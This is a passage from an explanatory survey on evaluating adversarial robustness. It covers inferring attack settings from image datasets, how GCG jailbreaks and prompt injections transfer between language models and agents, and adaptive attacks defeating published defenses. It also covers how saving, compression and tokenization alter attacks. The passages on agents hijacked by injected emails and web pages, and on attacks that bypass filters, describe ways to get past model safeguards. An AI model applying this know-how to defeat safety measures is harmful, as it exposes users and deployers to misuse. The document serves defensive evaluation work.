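An evaluator who has both the clean and altered versions of an image can learn a lot about the attack settings by subtracting one from the other. The largest absolute difference in any pixel value is the smallest $\ell_\infty$ budget that could have allowed the change. If it is exactly 8 on the 0 to 255 scale in all of 1,000 pairs, the maker almost certainly set epsilon to 8/255.

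The distribution of the differences gives clues about the method. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the simplest attacks, takes a single step:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(f(x),y)\right).$$

Here $\ell$ measures the model's error, and the gradient $\nabla_x\ell$ shows whether raising or lowering each color value increases it. The sign function keeps only that direction, so nearly every value moves up or down by the full epsilon. The exceptions are mostly values already near 0 or 255. PGD takes smaller steps and often leaves many values at the limit and others short of it. An attack with a fixed $\ell_2$ budget tends to produce changes of similar total length, but with no common limit on the change to any single value. A patch changes only one block of pixels.

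Some adversarial datasets have no single epsilon. The early version of Foolbox searched for the smallest FGSM step that fooled the model on each image. Its output would show the flat pattern of FGSM, but the maximum perturbation would differ between images.

An attack may use less than its full budget, so the largest change found by subtraction is only a lower bound on epsilon. Subtraction also can't detect images that the maker discarded. Rounding or compression after the attack can blur the pattern, and an original that was cropped or resized differently will produce large differences that the attack did not cause.

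### When the originals are missing

Gong and colleagues tried to reconstruct the originals by training a network on pairs of clean and altered photographs to estimate the clean image from the altered one. Subtracting that estimate from the altered image gives an estimate of the change. The network was trained to keep each estimate close to the real original, pixel by pixel, and to meet two goals for a classifier's answers. The classifier should give the estimated original the same label as the real one, and adding the estimated change to the real original should cause the same mistake as the real attack.

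On test images from familiar attacks, the estimated original had the same label as the real one 85.71% of the time, and the estimated change reproduced the attack's result 80.43% of the time. A network trained only to minimize pixel error came closer to the original pixels but scored only 42.80% and 71.97% on the same two measures. So a reconstruction can look better and still miss the small details that fooled the classifier.

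The method also worked on AutoAttack, the set of attacks that RobustBench uses, although the network had not seen it in training. The labels of the originals matched 94.58% of the time, and the estimated change reproduced the attack's result 88.39% of the time. On Wasserstein attacks, which limit how far brightness moves across a picture instead of how much each pixel value changes, the first rate was 97.5% but the second was only 37.5%. When Gong and colleagues designed an attack to get past the reconstruction, the rates were 36.29% and 57.11%. Even a match does not guarantee that the estimated change has the right size, so these rates overstate how well someone could read epsilon from it.

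Other researchers train networks to identify the settings without reconstructing labels. Nicholson and Emanuele used 17 classes: four attacks at four budgets each, plus a patch attack. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Given the exact changes the attack made to each image, their network named the right class 99.4% of the time. Given only the altered images, it averaged 54.84%, and the result varied widely between training runs. They then used a JPEG-compressed copy of each altered image, which loses much of the fine detail, as a substitute for the original and subtracted it from the altered image. This raised accuracy to 85.05%. When they added four smaller $\ell_2$ budgets, accuracy dropped to 72.11%, compared with 97.18% using the exact changes.

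In *PRAT*, Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) also found attacks with small budgets harder to identify. Their system chose among 13 attacks and was right 80.14% of the time. It recognized 94.5% of FGSM images at an epsilon of 16 but only 74.9% at an epsilon of 2. For attacks missing from its training data, the system only had to name which of three broad families the attack belonged to, and it was right 57.2% of the time. This last result is the most relevant to a file of unknown origin, because its maker may have used an attack outside the 13.

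Their dataset also shows that explicit labels need checking. The text classifies Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur and salt-and-pepper noise as attacks that use only the model's decisions, but a table lists all three as gradient-based. Anyone using the table to select gradient-based attacks would also get many images with ordinary noise or blur.

Some reported accuracies depend on unusually easy conditions. *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports identifying the attack and source model together in 97.90% of ImageNet cases, according to its results table (the text gives 95.78%, but the table's rows average to the higher figure). When a network also had to identify the exact setting, from 20 possibilities for each attack, accuracy was 94.15% for FGSM, 63.45% for PGD and 26.05% for C&W, an attack designed to keep its change to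 the image as small as possible. The perturbation limits for FGSM and PGD ranged from 10/255 to 200/255. Even the smallest is larger than the common 8/255, and the largest would be obvious to any viewer, so accuracy on typical benchmark images may well be lower.

In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether an image can also reveal which model its maker attacked. They used attacks on 135 networks that differed in design. For one type of network, they tried to identify three traits: the size of its filters, its activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) and the share of connections that its developers had removed. Each trait had three possible values, so random guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10.

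| Attack | From the altered image | From an estimated change | From the true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.80% | 94.15% | 96.89% |
| PGD ($\ell_\infty$) | 66.62% | 83.20% | 95.07% |
| C&W | 35.42% | 64.46% | 96.66% |
| NES | 40.80% | 58.85% | 83.33% |
| Square ($\ell_\infty$) | 38.92% | 44.14% | 44.37% |

FGSM, PGD and C&W use the source model's parameters to calculate their changes to an input. NES estimates the useful direction by querying the model, and Square tries random changes and keeps those that help. Square depends least on the model's internal structure, which would explain why even the true change reveals little about the model.

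The method worked poorly on attack types that were new to it, unless they resembled familiar ones. Yao and colleagues also found that when attacks transfer easily between two models, it is hard to tell which model an attack came from. This is a problem for benchmarks because the inputs most worth downloading are those that work on many models.

Older studies also had mixed results. Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, distinguished three attacks on CIFAR-10 with 50% to 78% accuracy, depending on the source model and the norm, but could not recover the setting of one of them, DeepFool. *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2021) was more successful with PGD. Its network correctly classified 95.3% to 99.9% of the images from three variants that, judging by their labels, differ in the number and size of their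 steps. But it correctly classified only 86.4% of unaltered images and attributed the rest to an attack.

Together, these experiments support using such a network to check a maker's stated settings, especially for a common attack with a fairly large budget. They give much less reason to rely on one when the maker hasn't stated any settings.

### Releases with and without settings

Pintor and colleagues documented ImageNet-Patch well enough that users don't have to infer most of the attack settings. Their patches measure 50 by 50 pixels on images of 224 by 224, about 5% of the area. They optimized each patch on 20 images for 5,000 rounds against AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet, with rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and shifts of up to 68 pixels from the center. They named the ten target labels and placed every patch on the same 5,000 photographs that RobustBench uses, producing 50,000 altered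 images. They also released the patches and the evaluation code.

They use "robust accuracy" to mean the average accuracy over random positions and angles of the patch, whereas the definition above takes the worst allowed change. An average cannot be lower than the worst case, so their figures are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy. They describe the evaluation as a quick approximation.

Armory's *Adversarial Datasets* page, which documents ready-made data for an evaluation toolkit, is less complete. It usually lists the type of attack and whether it was targeted, and names the source model for some sets, such as ResNet50 for a set of 1,000 ImageNet images, but it doesn't give epsilon or the number of steps. Most of the stored datasets include both clean and altered versions, so an evaluator can measure the changes to the paired images directly. The exception is APRICOT, a set of photographs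 of real scenes containing printed patches, which have no clean counterparts.

Armory also lists "adversarial" datasets that contain no attack yet. The images in D-APRICOT and CARLA include a green area, where the software inserts a patch during the test. Running a model on the unmodified files would only show how it handles green shapes. A sample configuration for stored data also labels the attacker's knowledge as "white". An evaluator who copied that line but tested a model other than the source model would wrongly record a white-box attack, because the attack never used the tested model's parameters.

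TCAB's creators recorded the attacks that produced its texts and the rule for keeping those texts, but collections of jailbreak prompts often describe only the prompts. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) uses a Hugging Face dataset that labels each prompt as benign or as a jailbreak. This label suits the paper's purpose of detecting jailbreaks from a model's internal activity, but it is not enough for a benchmark, because a prompt can be an obvious jailbreak attempt without ever having worked on any model.

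*The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) combines every tactic in its pool with each of about 28,000 plain requests, so 100 tactics would yield 2.8 million prompts. Six language models sorted the plain requests by type of cyberattack. This sorting is useful for identifying a prompt's topic, but the prompt's inclusion in the collection shows only that someone combined a tactic with a request. The success rate on such a collection could be very low because many combinations make little sense.

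Readers can infer some of the missing information about an attack from the wording of its prompt. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026) sorts published attacks by visible patterns, such as an invented persona or a false claim of authority. It places attacks that rely on an automated search partly or wholly outside this scheme, since the finished text does not show how many candidates the search rejected. One earlier study counted an "adaptive attack" as successful if any of the study's other attacks succeeded, and readers could not infer that rule from any single prompt.

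An advantage of collections built from plain requests is that the evaluator can run each request with and without its tactic. The difference in results shows how much the tactic helps against the model under test, whatever details are missing from the file.

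## Does resisting old attacks show that a model is robust?

A test on downloaded attacks is a static evaluation, in which the inputs stay the same whatever the target model does. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker changes the attack in response to the target's outputs. Real attackers can often adapt, so evaluators need to know how well a good score on stored attacks predicts results against new ones.

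### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

An attack on an image classifier searches for a small change that moves the picture across the boundary between two labels. A second classifier's boundary is usually in a slightly different place, so the same change may not move the picture across it. Similarly, a GCG string tuned to one model may have no effect on another. Plain-language tricks, such as a false claim of authority, depend less on one model's internals, but they can still fail on a model whose developer has prepared it for them.

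If the target fails on a stored attack, the evaluator has found a real weakness, provided that the item is valid and the judge is right. If the target passes, either the model is robust or the attack only suited its source model, which is why stored images give no more than an upper bound on robust accuracy. Bayes' rule shows how unequal the two results are as evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{robust}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{fragile}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{robust})}{P(\text{fragile})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{robust})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{fragile})}.$$

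Suppose a stored attack works on 5% of fragile models and 1% of robust ones. Resisting the attack multiplies the odds that a model is robust by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, while failing to resist it divides those odds by 5.

Passing many different attacks can be stronger evidence of robustness than passing one. If the evaluator ran 100 such attacks and their results were independent, passing all of them would multiply the odds that the model is robust by about 62. But strings that one attack produced on one source model tend to fail together, so after the first pass, the other 99 may add little evidence.

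### Transfer between language models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that jailbreak strings made with GCG do not reliably work on other models. Many researchers had believed that one string could jailbreak almost any model, because Zou and colleagues had used GCG to make strings on open models that also worked on proprietary ones such as GPT-3.5. Meade and colleagues made new strings with the same method and measured how much each raised the share of harmful replies from 13 open models. For strings made on the same groups of models that Zou and colleagues had used, the average rise was zero on three of the 13. Strings made on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa.

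Some of these attacks were weak to begin with. Strings made on the larger Llama 2 model raised its own rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They point out that a company may have quietly patched a proprietary model against known strings, in which case resisting those strings would show only that the patch works.

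More recent results come from tests of agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG to make prompt injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and then ran them unchanged on seven other models. They tested 20 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal and used software to check whether the agent had carried out the attacker's goal. They included only pairings in which the attack had sometimes worked on Qwen3-4B, so the low success rates on the other models are not just the result of bad attacks.

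| Target model | Injections made for one task | Injections made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source model) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

An evaluator who downloaded these injections and ran them on GPT-5 would report that the model resisted at least 98% of them. But Hofer and colleagues also attacked GPT-5 directly, by having another language model revise each injection after seeing GPT-5's response. On a larger set of 80 pairings, the better version of this attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. Over four independent attempts, it succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairings.

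This comparison does not isolate the effect of aiming at GPT-5, because the second method was also stronger on Qwen3-4B, where it succeeded about twice as often as GCG. But on GPT-5 it succeeded more than four times as often as the transferred GCG injections, which worked less than 1% of the time on the same 80 pairings. Some of the difference therefore probably comes from aiming at GPT-5.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) helps explain the pattern. It covers 20 open-weight models from three families and identifies two predictors of transfer: how strongly a jailbreak works on its source model, and how similarly the two models represent text internally. When the researchers made a "student" model more like its "teacher", prompts written for the student worked better on the teacher, so the similarity seems to be a cause of transfer. This fits the higher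 rates within the Qwen family. It is also consistent with the failed transfer between the Llama 2 models, since those strings barely worked on their source model.

How hard the source model was to break also matters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 models with prompt injections in emails, code and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no sign of it. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The organizers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on the same 13 models and two others.

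The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models.

Two other studies of agents found the same asymmetry. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), injections that worked on GPT-5 transferred to other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Even the lower figure far exceeds the rates for GCG strings on unrelated models, perhaps because these injections use ordinary persuasion. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on an earlier competition, adds that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses.

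Resisting attacks that broke a strong model is therefore much better evidence of robustness than resisting attacks that broke a weak one. If a dataset doesn't list its source models, the evaluator can't tell which kind of evidence they have.

The public release from the 2026 competition is an extreme case. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but had not transferred to any of the closed models, presumably to avoid releasing attacks that still worked on widely used products. Anyone who runs those 95 attacks on one of the closed models should expect a success rate near zero, because the organizers chose only attacks that had failed on those models. The same models would do worse on the full set, which the organizers run for other researchers on request.

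### Transfer between image classifiers

For images, it matters a great deal whether the source model had a defense. The most common defense is adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on adversarial images so that it learns to resist them. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026, first released in November 2025), Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum tested nine attacks across 181 defended and undefended models. The table gives the target models' average error rates, and its last row uses a defended source model of median robustness.

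| Source of the images | Undefended targets, CIFAR-10 | Defended targets, CIFAR-10 | Undefended targets, ImageNet | Defended targets, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.98% | 12.28% | 24.22% | 28.34% |
| Undefended models | 77.41% | 14.82% | 57.43% | 30.04% |
| A defended model | 26.83% | 21.28% | 32.38% | 32.56% |

Attacks worked best when the source and target models were both defended or both undefended. An evaluator who tested a defended CIFAR-10 model only on images made with undefended sources would see its error rate rise by about 2.5 points and might conclude that the defense had nearly solved the problem. The strongest attack from a defended source added 17.19 points, compared with 4.61 for the strongest from an undefended source.

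Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether more robust defended models make better sources. They ranked the defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each of the ten to attack the others. For every attack, the correlation between the source's robustness and its success on other models was between −0.5 and 0.5, and they concluded that robustness was not a significant factor. But with ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

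A month later, *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reported that adversarial images transfer better when they are generated on adversarially trained models than on ordinary ones. Its transfer test used 2,000 ImageNet images, eight source models and 16 targets. Adversarially trained targets averaged 48.09% accuracy on images from ordinary sources but 13.16% on images from adversarially trained sources. Ordinary targets averaged 32.88% and 26.58%, respectively.

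The two studies' findings on whether robustness helps a source model can both be true, because they come from different comparisons. Awad and colleagues compared sources with and without adversarial training, while the November correlation covers only defended sources. Both studies found that defended sources work better against defended targets.

The two studies do conflict on undefended targets, where Fenaux and colleagues found undefended sources far more effective and Awad and colleagues found adversarially trained sources somewhat more effective. The December study allowed much larger changes to each ImageNet image (16/255, compared with 4/255). It also trained its models against changes of only 2/255, so those models may have stayed more like ordinary classifiers.

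One of the November results supports that second explanation. An attack called LGV retrains the source model before using it, which Fenaux and colleagues think may weaken the model's defense. With LGV, the most robust ImageNet source produced a 56.15% error rate on undefended targets, not far below the 63.13% from undefended sources. But neither study varied the strength of the training enough to settle the question.

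### When attackers adapt

Defenses that do well on fixed datasets have often failed badly against attacks designed to beat them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one model trained to resist prompt injections, the success rate was 2% with a fixed set of attacks and 96% with adaptive ones. One filter did better than the rest, but adaptive attacks still got past it 71% of the time.

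Automated adaptive attacks also miss weaknesses that people find. On a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no such test can prove a defense robust. At most, it can show that serious attempts to break the defense failed.

These results don't show how often attackers would succeed in practice. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken at all. They still consider filters useful for stopping less skilled attackers.

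In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues found a smaller gap in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, which tested seven existing defenses and an undefended model. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful static attack against each defense worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some defenses that static attacks rarely beat. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

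Adaptation may not explain all of this increase. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but, to save compute, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they drew from cases already known to be vulnerable. The success rate would probably have been higher on those 40 even without adaptation. He and colleagues also propose their own defense, which kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. That is a good result, but the defense still needs testing by people motivated to break it.

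In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic warns that fixed datasets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and it also reports adaptive tests. The two kinds of test can rank models differently. On a benchmark of attacks collected in a competition, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 2.6% against Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Claude Sonnet 5. In an adaptive test of web browsing without additional safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

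The reversal may be due more to browsing than to adaptation. Either way, someone who chose a browsing agent by its score on the stored attacks would have picked the more vulnerable model. No attack in the browsing test succeeded against either model when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were on.

### What fixed datasets are still good for

Fixed datasets are still useful for finding failures with little effort. If a model fails on attacks from two years ago, a developer can tell that it has a problem without running a more laborious adaptive test. Fixed datasets also work well as regression tests, in which a developer reruns the same items after each update to check that old weaknesses have not come back.

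Fixed datasets also allow comparisons between models, as long as the evaluator considers where the attacks came from. In the rerun of competition attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 45% and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, on 16%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro because it was the source model for some of the attacks. The organizers took at most nine attacks per model from each of 41 scenarios, so no more than 369 of the 2,679 could have come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked on it again, Gemini 2.5 Pro must have failed on about 36% of the rest, while Gemini 3 Pro failed on at most 19% of them, so most of the improvement looks real.

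Anthropic handles the same problem by warning that Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the competition benchmark are not directly comparable, since the attacks came from a competition that included that model. Dataset makers can also reduce the bias from the start. For FORTRESS, the national security dataset described earlier, Scale Labs had its experts write prompts against a balanced mix of leading models.

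A good score is least informative when the developer has already seen the attacks, since they can train the model on those attacks without making it much safer against others.

### Making attacks in-house

Evaluators who generate their own attacks know every setting, can aim the attacks directly at the system being tested, and can use inputs that no model has seen in training. If they attack well, this is clearly better than a downloaded dataset for judging how that system would hold up against a determined attacker.

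That condition is hard to meet because a developer who wants good results has little reason to keep attacking after the first few failures, and even a sincere effort can be weak. When Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5 write injections intended to work across many tasks, the attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against GPT-5 as the target. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them, the success rate was 0.4%. In their initial setup, GPT-5-mini often refused to write an attack, and sometimes it wrote an injection that included a warning not to trust it. A team that used only GPT-5-mini as the attacker might have judged the target about 12 times safer than a team that used GPT-5.

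The word "adaptive" in a developer's report also needs checking. For its coding test, Anthropic attacked its latest models with an outside tool that had learned to attack earlier models on the same 40 scenarios. With extended thinking on, the attack success rate fell from 7.03% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 was among those earlier models, part of the improvement may only reflect attacks transferring imperfectly to Opus 5. In other ways the test was harsher than real life, since the tool got 200 attempts at each scenario and had already been trained on the test cases.

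Outsiders also have trouble comparing such reports. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has one section on prompt injection, which covers known attacks against connectors and gives a robustness score (higher is better). Anthropic reports attack success rates (lower is better) in several settings and for different numbers of attempts, so readers can't convert one company's figures into the other's.

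A third party can write new attacks and keep them private, which removes the developer's conflict of interest but makes the results hard to check. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* describes one such dataset of 1,000 prompts written by ten full-time testers. A company staff member who had not written any prompts or seen any model's replies chose which prompts to use, and three specialists had to agree before a reply counted as highly harmful.

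Scale AI also acknowledged that its results might be biased because its testers had trained mostly on Llama-2-13B-Chat, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. This could have lowered those models' scores, because the testers knew their weak points, or raised them, because the models' developers might have trained on earlier attacks. Outsiders could not tell which effect was larger without the prompts. The same team also wrote the prompts and graded the replies, so any shared blind spot would have affected both.

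The leaderboard listed the number of highly harmful replies each model gave to the 1,000 prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first with 8, Llama 3.1 405B had 10, and GPT-4o came last with 67. The margins of error were 8, 8 and 17, so GPT-4o did clearly worse than the top two, whose order could easily have been different. Scale AI gave the models' developers its figures on which tactics worked against which models, but did not publish them because they could help attackers.

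Scale AI had good reasons to keep its datasets private, namely to prevent contamination and overfitting, and it said it planned to have trusted outside organizations review its work. But the secrecy became a bigger drawback after Scale AI retired the leaderboard in January 2025. Other researchers can't run newer models on the same test without the prompts, so the old scores have little use as a baseline.

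FAR.AI's ranking, mentioned earlier, is a compromise in which an outside group generates attacks and runs the same ones on every model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker using the group's tools would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyberattacks. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every area tested cost $58. The group found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

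A cost is probably more useful than a pass mark because it shows how hard the testers tried, but it still depends on the attacker. FAR.AI's headline figures assume little effort or skill, and expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. The group also withheld some attacks, and it says that a model with no known universal jailbreak is not certified as secure.

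## Will the same data give others the same result?

Two laboratories that test the same model on the same fixed set of attacks may get different scores. The inputs that reach the model often differ slightly from the ones the dataset's maker tested, because saving, loading and formatting can all change them. Even when the inputs match, the laboratories may run different code, choose different subsets or use different judges.

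### Saving an image

Most image attacks compute with fractional color values, but a PNG or JPEG file normally stores each value as an integer from 0 to 255. If an attack raises a value from 100 to 100.4, saving the image rounds it back to 100 and erases the change. If the attack raises the value to 108 instead, the file keeps the full change.

Rounding to the nearest integer moves a value by at most half a level. That is about 6% of an 8-level change, but it can wipe out a change of less than half a level. Attacks that look for the smallest change that will fool a model therefore suffer most. Many of them measure size with the $\ell_2$ norm and spread the change thinly over the whole picture. If a change with an $\ell_2$ size of 0.5 is even across the 150,528 color values of a 224 × 224 photograph, each value moves by

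$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\times 255\approx 0.33$$

levels, and rounding erases all of it. On a small CIFAR-10 image, the same $\ell_2$ size works out to about 2.3 levels per value, most of which would survive. Attacks of this kind also tend to stop just past the boundary between two labels, so losing even part of the change can restore the correct answer.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the C&W attack, treated rounding as a minor problem, reporting a slight loss of quality that a search changing one pixel at a time could always repair. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) found much larger losses in tests of 20 open-source attack tools. Converting the images to whole numbers lowered the success rate of 14 tools, and for 8 of them the gap exceeded 50%. In the worst cases, success fell from 100% to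 10%. Drops that large are hard to dismiss, although Bu and colleagues had a reason to stress the problem because they were also introducing an attack that searches only among whole-number images.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, compared how often attacks on ImageNet photographs still worked after rounding to the nearest whole number and after truncating, which drops everything after the decimal point.

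| Attacked model | C&W, rounded | C&W, truncated | PGD, rounded | PGD, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 24.59% | 82.00% | 96.07% | 96.07% |
| ResNet-50 | 27.21% | 78.95% | 96.66% | 96.79% |
| VGG16-BN | 33.71% | 75.32% | 95.49% | 95.77% |

Truncating probably does less harm to C&W because it enlarges some of the small changes. If the attack lowers a value from 100 to 99.6, rounding restores 100, but truncating gives 99, which enlarges the change to a full level. So two people could save the same C&W images with different conversion rules and publish files of very different strength. When Zhu and colleagues chose the direction of each conversion to help the attack, C&W succeeded 95.49% to 98.07% of the time. Their method works partly as an extra attack step, so those figures may be a little higher than the success rate before saving.

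Other fixed-budget attacks may not survive as well as PGD did, because Zhu and colleagues allowed PGD a maximum change of 0.3. That is about 77 levels if their color values ran from 0 to 1, far above the common budget of 8 levels. Their results for images tested on other models are more reassuring for users of downloaded benchmarks. Across a dozen attacks designed to transfer, their method beat the ordinary conversions by only about 1 percentage point on average.

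Saving an adversarial image as a PNG rounds its pixel values to whole numbers. If a dataset's maker measures the attack's success rate before saving, the published rate applies to images that nobody can download. According to *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019), many papers measure their changes on rounded images, but some don't mention whether they did. The maker can find the success rate for the published files by reloading and testing them. Uploading the unrounded values would preserve the attack, but it would assume an attacker who can send fractional values to the model, which someone submitting ordinary image files can't do.

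### JPEG and resizing

PNG stores whole-number pixel values exactly, but JPEG changes them to save space. JPEG separates brightness from color, usually averages the color over blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, and stores fine detail less precisely. Since small adversarial changes consist largely of fine detail, JPEG compression can remove them.

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, applied FGSM to ImageNet photographs and then compressed the altered images at quality 75. Changing pixel values by one level cut the network's average probability for its original answer from about 0.6 to under 0.15, and compression brought it back to just over 0.4. With changes of 5 or 10 levels, compression hardly helped. They also added the same compression errors to the one-level images in shuffled positions. These images still fooled the network,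 so random disturbance alone doesn't explain the recovery.

In newer tests on models that read both images and text, attacks lost anywhere from a moderate share of their effect to nearly all of it. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026), researchers altered the figures in scientific papers to raise an AI reviewer's scores. A PGD attack raised scores by 12.19 points with the original files and by 8.91 after resizing and JPEG compression, a loss of about 27%. Two other attacks lost about the same share.

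*MissClick* (2026) covers attacks on models that decide where to click on a screen. JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced the success of targeted attacks to below 5% on both models tested, though the attacker had not prepared for compression. Compression also lowered one model's accuracy on clean screenshots from 84.20% to 79.25%. An evaluator who compresses only the altered images could therefore attribute errors caused by compression to the attack.

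Stating the JPEG quality isn't always enough to describe what happened to a file. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) tested images that researchers had optimized to improve a model's accuracy on certain tasks. Like adversarial images, these depended on precise pixel values. Saving them as JPEGs at quality 95, with otherwise default settings, lowered three models' accuracy by 5.2, 4.2 and 34.0 percentage points. Averaging the color over blocks caused nearly all of the loss, and JPEG without that step was harmless. Resizing lowered the same models' accuracy by 21 to 39 points.

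Resizing does so much damage because it computes each new pixel from several old ones, which smooths out a carefully placed pattern. The result depends on the formula, and *SysNoise* (2023) reports that formulas with the same name can give different results in different software packages. Loading can also cause differences. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) points out that the JPEG standard does not require every program to recover identical pixels from the same file.

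These differences can affect scores even without an attack. In *MLModelScope* (2020), leaving out the usual step of cropping each photograph to its center changed accuracy by 1.45% to 7.5%, depending on the model. Even when matching content hashes show that two laboratories have the same file, their models may receive different pixels.

### From characters to tokens

Text can also change between the maker's computer and the evaluator's model, for example when two programs use different character encodings, which are rules for storing characters as bytes. If one program writes "é" in the common UTF-8 encoding and another reads the file under an older Windows encoding, the letter becomes "Ã©". A plain request would still be readable, but a GCG string full of unusual symbols might stop working. Cleaning scripts that remove spaces or line breaks can do similar damage.

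Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split may not match the one the attack used, because GCG chooses tokens rather than text, and some sequences of tokens can never result from typed text. For example, an attack might choose "un" followed by "til". Once someone saves these as "until", the tokenizer may turn the word into a single token, and the model receives a different input even though the text looks the same.

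A careful attack program converts each candidate to text and back, and discards it if the tokens change. Beyer and colleagues found that nanoGCG, a widely used version of GCG, does this but can miss tokens that merge where the attack string meets the rest of the prompt. They also report that nanoGCG and HarmBench's attack code often fail to exclude special tokens, reserved markers that an ordinary user can't enter. A prompt that relies on such a token might work only in its maker's laboratory.

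Even one invisible token can change the result when someone creates the attack. Llama 2 starts every reply with a token that stands for a space, and the attacker has to include it in the reply that GCG aims for. GCG found a working prompt within 250 steps for 91% of 100 HarmBench requests when Beyer and colleagues included the token, and for 63% when they left it out. Leaving it out causes no error message, and the space usually disappears when the software displays the reply.

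### One attack, six configurations

Before a chat model receives a prompt, software wraps it in a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends and where the system prompt goes. A company that hosts a model normally applies the template itself, but someone who runs an open model has to choose both the template and the numerical precision. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 saves memory but changes the calculations slightly.

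Beyer and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by running GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the first 100 HarmBench requests. They counted an attack as successful if any prompt tried during the search produced a harmful reply. The token filter in the table excludes prompts that no user could type.

| Chat template | Token filter | Precision | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face default | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
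| Meta's recommended | nanoGCG's | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's recommended | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Meta's recommended | Allows non-ASCII characters | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta's recommended | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system prompt | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

ASCII is a basic set of English letters, digits and symbols. The row with other characters allowed is only weak evidence of their effect, because with 100 requests a 4-point gap could easily be chance. The 30-point drop without a system prompt is much too large to be chance. Many people would expect a model to be easier to attack without a system prompt, so guessing the direction of such effects is risky.

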